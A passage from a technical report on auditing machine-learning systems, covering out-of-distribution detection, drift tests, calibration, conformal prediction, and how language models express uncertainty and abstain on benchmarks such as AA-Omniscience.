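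On ImageNet, the fitted detector's AUROC was 98.9% on the familiar OOD data set and 91.7% on the held-out one. VarRatio, which uses no OOD data, reached 89.1%, so about three-quarters of the detector's apparent gain over VarRatio came from recognizing a particular data set. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector scored 94.5% on the familiar data and 74.7% on the held-out data, which is worse than VarRatio's 80.8%. A developer who tested only on the familiar data would have reported that the ImageNet detector misses 5% of OOD images, but it misses 35% of those from a new source.

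A control experiment supports this explanation. Lee and Kang fitted detectors to the distances between an input and every class, either in a fixed order by class or sorted by size. Both versions contain the same numbers, but only the fixed order shows which classes the input resembles, which can identify the data set it came from. On ImageNet, the gap between familiar and held-out data was 8.3 percentage points with the fixed order and 3.1 with sorting.

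They also derived a formula for the gap, measured in standard deviations of the detector's score:

gap = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the shift from the average features of normal data to those of the new OOD data set, and θ is the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other OOD data sets. If both shifts point in the same direction, θ is zero and the detector's performance does not drop. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the measured gaps on ImageNet. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set produced no gap, so modest fitting can be harmless. The evidence comes from two image benchmarks, but holding out a whole source of OOD data is an easy remedy in any field.

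Rankings of detectors change between data sets too. Park and colleagues compared 13 earlier detectors with their own, which measures how sharply the energy curves around an input's features. On ImageNet, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC of 97.1% for textures, the second-best result. On SSB-hard, a near OOD set of object classes similar to ImageNet's, its AUROC was 62.6%, second to last. Another detector, ASH, which simplifies the network's activations before scoring, had the best average on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The best variant of Park and colleagues' detector improved the average AUROC over four benchmarks by 1.6 points, a small gain compared with these differences between data sets.

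### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, which is far better than any result in the table. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a million inputs include 1,000 OOD ones, of which the detector catches 950. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs. The share of alarms that are right is

950 / (950 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%

AUROC and FPR95 don't measure what share of alarms are correct, because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs must flag fewer than one normal input in 1,000 for half of its alarms to be correct.

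The fallback must therefore be practical to use on about 5% of all inputs. A hospital may accept having a radiologist review that share of its X-rays. A highway driving system that checks ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, which drivers would not tolerate. Its developer could require several alarms in a row, but the car would then react later to a real problem. False alarms also tend to occur on successive images, so this rule would remove fewer of them than if they were independent.

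### Limits in theory

Fang and five colleagues asked in 2022 when OOD detection is learnable, which roughly means that an algorithm with enough training data can come as close as desired to the best detector available to it, whatever OOD data turn up later. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) gives a necessary condition for learnability and proves that in some settings no algorithm can succeed. The bell curves around 2 and −2 illustrate the difficulty, because the training data are identical in both cases but the best detector for one is nearly the worst for the other.

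The theorems do not rule out useful detectors. Fang notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice and works out when learning is possible in several practical settings. Uniform learnability requires one amount of training data to suffice in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several problems that are impossible under the uniform definition become possible under the non-uniform one. However, an auditor does not know which case will arise and so may be unable to say how much data is enough. Any claim that a detector works on all unfamiliar inputs needs assumptions about those inputs, and the developer should state them.

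### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect OOD detector would not catch every error. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a safety monitor should reject all other inputs. They knew which of their test images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect detector, which they tested on 27 OOD data sets with two networks each. When the OOD images showed classes unknown to the network, the detector typically still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also got some normal images wrong.

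The detector can also reject correct answers. One network in the study classified 93.7% of normal images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers made the images much brighter. A perfect detector of brightened images would reject all of the brightened images, including the 80.4% that the network got right. Li and colleagues add that teaching a model to be unsure about unfamiliar images can make it worse at recognizing familiar objects under new conditions. In their experiment, this training cut accuracy on altered images by more than 10%.

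OOD detection is well justified for new classes. If a traffic-sign assistant is shown a type of sign it has no label for, its answer must be wrong, so an alarm is always justified. Guérin and colleagues concede this. Garov and Chaudhuri also think OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, and errors on normal inputs should arguably be handled by uncertainty estimates instead. The objection to OOD detection is much stronger for rain, blur or a new camera, because the model may still answer correctly. For known conditions, an auditor can settle the matter by running the model and detector together on labeled data and counting how many wrong and how many right answers the detector blocks.

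Two papers on camera-based aircraft landing build on this distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that many existing OOD detectors can serve as error detectors if developers judge them by how well they anticipate errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding the model's answer when the internal features it normally relies on are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output seems confident.

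Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, score the input and the prediction together. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is for models that predict quantities, such as the later state of a fluid. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs. For a new input x and prediction f(x), it then estimates

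log p(x, f(x)) = log p(x) + log p(f(x) | x)

The first term of the joint likelihood is low when the input is unusual, and the second is low when the prediction does not fit the input. The joint likelihood correlated strongly with the size of the error on simulated physics, satellite images and brain tumor scans. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* notes that scores based on the input alone can fail completely. Because the method still compares new cases with old ones, outdated predictions will continue to look plausible if the correct answers change, as they did when the threshold for high blood pressure changed.

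### Drift across many inputs

A hospital that replaces its X-ray machine may see no single image that looks strange, although all of them are slightly darker. Schweighofer and colleagues detect such drift by comparing a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch. A neural network first encodes each input as a shorter list of features. A two-sample test then checks, for each feature, whether both batches could come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

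D = max_t |F_reference(t) − F_recent(t)|

With 64 features, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test from 5% to 0.08%. If each batch has 1,000 independent inputs, a gap of about 9 percentage points in any feature triggers an alarm. With 100,000 inputs, 0.9 points is enough. A busy system will therefore detect many shifts too small to matter. Testing features one by one can also miss a change in how they combine. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest kernel tests, which compare all features at once, but standard versions lose power when there are many features.

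Repetition causes false alarms as well. A weekly test at the 5% level will raise two or three a year even if nothing changes. For slow drift, Mittag and colleagues include the cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations over time:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

Here e_t is the quantity being monitored, ν is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A lasting change makes g_t climb until it crosses a threshold, but a brief fault may barely raise it. In tests on a simulated lunar lander, several detectors recognized disturbed sensor readings well but had difficulty with delayed ones, presumably because a late reading looks normal in itself.

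An alarm about drift does not establish that performance has fallen. If the paint factory makes more red parts and the scratch detector meets its requirement for each color, the shift is harmless. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore combine drift tests with checks on freshly labeled data. They also give a bound for cases where labels are scarce:

|error_old − error_new| ≤ d(p_old, p_new)

The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to any set of inputs. If d is 0.03, the error rate can rise by at most three percentage points. This bound assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it does not hold under concept shift. A monitoring plan therefore needs a budget for new labels even when the drift tests detect no change.

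Retraining on recent data may restore performance, but the network can lose older knowledge, and the earlier test result does not apply to the new version. Testing one version after another until one passes would make passing by luck too likely. Schweighofer and colleagues propose, as one solution, to test the versions in order, each at the full 5% significance level, and to stop permanently at the first failure.

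### What TÜV Austria's catalog asks of a detector

In TÜV Austria's audits, the developer must declare the OOD scenarios the system might meet, much as it defines the operating domain. It must then collect test data from each scenario, choose the detector's threshold on validation data and measure detection on separate test data. The auditors also examine whether the method suits the application and what the system does after an alarm.

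For the traffic-sign assistant, the scenarios might be foreign signs, snow-covered signs and a dirty lens. The audit would show how often the detector catches each of these, which is far more informative than a benchmark score, but not how it handles scenarios that nobody declared. Lee and Kang's results suggest that performance on declared scenarios can be a poor guide to performance on undeclared ones, particularly if the developer built the detector using examples of the declared scenarios. An auditor could get some evidence about undeclared scenarios by adding one of their own and keeping it secret until the test.

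The tests also do not measure how often each scenario will occur, which determines how many alarms will be false. Trial operation can at least measure the total alarm rate. It should also include the people who have to respond, since a driver who has seen fifty false alarms may ignore the next one.

Declaring scenarios is harder for models with very broad training data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data is ill-defined for models that process both images and text, and that outsiders often cannot see the training data. They collected about 40,000 cases in which common objects are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form. The ten models they tested did notably worse on these cases. The boundary is easier to draw for a single task. The bank with the card-payment assistant, for example, could declare mortgage questions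 out of scope and test whether the assistant passes them to an employee.

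## Checking whether a system knows when it is uncertain

Some inputs pass the OOD detector but are still hard to judge, such as a blurred X-ray from the usual machine. The system should report low confidence on these inputs so that a radiologist can take over. An auditor has to check whether it does so both before and after a distribution shift.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

A classifier assigns a probability p(y) to each possible answer y. The entropy of these probabilities,

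H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y),

measures how widely they are spread. It is 0 bits if one answer has probability 1, and 1 bit if two answers have probability ½ each.

The entropy of a single network's output doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. To find out, consider all the network weights w that fit the training data D, giving more weight to those that fit better. The most common split, which Schweighofer and colleagues also present, is

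H(p(y | x, D)) = E_w[H(p(y | x, w))] + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side, the entropy of the average prediction, is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty and is zero if all the networks make the same prediction.

Developers can't train every network that fits the data, so they train a few copies from different random starting weights, called a deep ensemble, and average over them. Suppose two networks estimate the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia. If both give 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

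Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute than deep ensembles because it needs only one trained network. Schweighofer and colleagues report that deep ensembles perform very well in experiments, and that researchers still debate how these measures behave in different settings. Networks trained on the same data can share mistakes. If they all learned from the same mislabeled X-rays, they may agree on a wrong diagnosis, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

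### Calibration error and what it hides

A system is calibrated if P(right | confidence = c) = c for every confidence c that it states. To measure deviations, testers usually sort N answers into bins B_s by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) × |acc(B_s) − conf(B_s)|

Here acc(B_s) is the share of correct answers in bin B_s, and conf(B_s) is the average confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0.05 means the two differ by five percentage points on average.

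A system can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero overall and still be miscalibrated within groups. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, 500 for group A and 500 for group B. It gets 90% right in group A and 70% in group B, which makes 450 + 350 = 800 right answers, or exactly 80%, so the ECE is zero. If the system is later used only on group B, with the same confidence and accuracy, it will be overconfident by 10 percentage points. An auditor can find this problem in advance by computing the ECE for each group.

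Small tests can overstate a system's expected calibration error (ECE). In a bin of 100 answers at 80% confidence, chance alone moves a perfectly calibrated system's accuracy away from 80% by about three percentage points on average, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error.

Confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model that always states the average frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The system in the example states 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, so nobody can use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

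A selective-prediction curve tests whether a system is more confident in the answers that are more likely to be correct. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, keeps only the most confident share (the coverage), and plots accuracy against coverage. If a system is 80% accurate and gives every answer 80% confidence, the ranking is arbitrary and accuracy stays at about 80% at any coverage. If it instead gives half the answers 90% confidence and the other half 70%, and these figures match its accuracy on each half, it reaches 90% accuracy at 50% coverage. The curve then also shows that the system must decline half of all cases to meet a minimum accuracy requirement of 90%. The curve cannot replace the calibration test, because halving every stated confidence would not change the ranking or the curve.

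### Calibration after a shift

Ovadia and colleagues provided early large-scale evidence that calibration gets worse under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers and tested them on pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. The table gives the ECE in percentage points across all distorted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
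|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number T, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on validation data. It works well on similar data but much less well under strong distortion. On advertising data with artificially scrambled categories, it raised the median error from 9.7 to 11.3 points. Ensembles held up best on images, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. But in a test that mixed DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

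*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image models, by contrast, tend to be underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older Vision Transformer. On the newer ImageNet pictures that Recht and colleagues collected, the ECE of the recent models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

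This is partly because two errors cancel out. Shift raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which brings an underconfident model closer to calibration. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this offset. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar data to 1.6 points, but under the strongest distortions it left the error of another recent model, EVA, 3.4 points higher than without scaling. An auditor should therefore ask for calibration results on shifted data, measured after any such correction.

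Studies from 2026 find that correcting a model's confidence after training is not enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under simulated cloud. Temperature scaling changed one model's calibration error from 40.0 to 40.3 points, and ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) instead changes how the model is trained, and reports a lower expected calibration error than most other methods at every level of distortion. Neither result lets an auditor infer a model's calibration under shift from its calibration on unshifted data.

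### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers instead of a single answer with a confidence. In split conformal prediction, the developer sets aside n labeled calibration cases that played no part in training. Each gets a score that is high if the model gave the right answer a low probability, for example s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x). If the sets may miss the right answer at a rate α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

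k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 999 calibration cases and a 90% target, k = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so q is the 900th smallest calibration score. For a new input, the system outputs every answer whose score is at most q. If a diagnosis's score is 1 minus its predicted probability and q is 0.85, the system outputs every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee holds if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. When it is, the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model produces large sets, so an auditor should also check their size.

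The 90% is an average over all cases. At the paint factory, where 80% of parts are blue, the sets might contain the right answer for 95% of blue parts and 70% of red ones, which averages to 90% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%). If the factory switched to red parts only, coverage would drop to 70%. The developer can set a separate threshold for each color, but needs enough calibration cases of each. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With one sample of 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between 88% and 92%.

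Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If heavy rain raises the scores, more than 10% of new cases will exceed the old threshold. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by giving each calibration case the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If the share of red parts rises from 20% to 50%, each red case gets a weight of 2.5 and each blue case a weight of 0.625. The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so it would not have helped when the threshold for high blood pressure changed. It also assumes that the developer knows the weights or can estimate them well. The calibration data must include every kind of input now in use, so weighting cannot help with green parts if the data contain none.

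Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the working miss rate α_t after each case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast α_t changes. After a miss, α_t falls and the next sets grow. The long-run miss rate approaches α under almost any shift, but only if the right answers keep arriving, so the method suits a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand much better than a diagnosis that takes months to confirm. The long-run average can also hide a week with many misses, because unnecessarily large sets at other times offset them.

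### Uncertainty in language models

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list. It generates text in small pieces called tokens, each with a probability that depends on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording. When asked how long a new bank card takes, a model may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean five days, but divide it among "five days," "5 days" and "within five days."

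Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. The tester asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If ten answers all mean five days, the entropy is 0 bits, even if they are worded differently. If seven mean five days, two mean three days and one means ten, the entropy is 1.16 bits. Schweighofer and colleagues note that most methods of this kind measure aleatoric uncertainty, because large language models are too big for anyone to estimate how much their parameters could reasonably vary.

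A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer also has low semantic entropy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, which semantic entropy would flag. But when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," it always answered either two or three. The correct answer is one, yet the entropy is at most 1 bit because the ten answers were split between only two numbers.

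Testers can also ask a model how confident it is. The model generates its reply as it does any other text, so the stated confidence may not match its accuracy unless training makes it match. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about a question. This improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike the training data, but the paper concludes that calibration on such data "remains challenging."

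### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading language models leads them to guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth may give partial credit for abstaining.

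They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs one point at t = 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. (The paper gives two points for 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.)

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees and adds that training often rewards answers for sounding confident. The argument shows that developers who optimize for these benchmarks have an incentive to produce models that guess, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing this incentive causes. Kalai and colleagues also give another cause. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to invent at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. Developers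 can also reward abstention in their own training, however public benchmarks score it.

### How often the models of 2026 abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes guessing. It put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models, without search tools, and told them to answer only if confident. The score is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with only 4.8, and just three models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

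Scores have since risen sharply. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, although this version dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Another Gemini model, Argon, has the lowest rate, 4%.

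Excluding partly correct answers, Carbon is right about 93% of the time when it answers, and Fable about 76%. But Fable answers many more questions, so the two results are single points on different selective-prediction curves and don't show which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The ranking also depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Fable would rank higher. At nine points per error, the same answers would give Carbon about 18 and Fable about −130, though both might decline more often if told of the penalty.

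The benchmark does not collect a confidence for each answer, so it cannot measure calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures it for several reasoning models. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the expected calibration error was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.08 for a method based on whether a model's repeated answers agree. A variant of this method that also used token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than token probabilities alone when moved from one set of math problems to another.

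### What the catalogs require

The most specific public requirements come from Fraunhofer IAIS, a sister institute of Fraunhofer HHI. Its *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the catalog that Autischer and colleagues tried out, treats uncertainty as a separate risk area. A developer who thinks a system needs no uncertainty estimate must justify this in detail. Otherwise, the developer must choose at least one metric, such as the ECE, and a target range for it. The test data must not have been used for training or calibration. The developer can also name groups for which the estimate should be equally good, and comparing them would expose the problem with groups A and B.

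The catalog also requires real-world tests that deliberately trigger the response to high uncertainty, such as a handover to a human. However, it lets the developer set the target range, and its section on uncertainty contains no measures for after deployment. Other sections require monitoring and regular checks, but an auditor should make sure that these include calibration, because it can change a lot under distribution shift.

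TÜV Austria's requirements cover the choice and evaluation of a method for estimating uncertainty, and what the system does when uncertainty is high. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that the true uncertainty of a prediction is usually unknown, so testers judge an estimate by how well it serves a purpose, such as selective prediction or finding errors. Their published description of the requirements gives no target values. In audits, they have seen developers use explanations of a model's output to show users how far to trust it. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates for that purpose.

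### Auditing with queries alone

An auditor who can only send queries to a system can still test much of this. For the bank's card-payment assistant, the auditor would draw labeled questions from the reference distribution, ask each one several times and request a confidence with every answer. The auditor could then compute calibration error for each group of customers, a selective-prediction curve and semantic entropy. The auditor can also add questions that have no answer, such as one about a fee the bank has never charged.

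The auditor can also use the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed, repeating the questions with instructions to answer only when more than 50%, 75% or 90% confident. The assistant's accuracy on the questions it answers should exceed each threshold, and it should decline more questions as the threshold rises. Jackson and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, which makes it practical to ask thousands of questions, but the auditor should check a sample of the grades by hand.

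An auditor who can only query the system cannot train an ensemble or confirm that the developer kept calibration data separate from training data. The operator could also replace the model without telling anyone, but the auditor might notice by repeating some questions every month.
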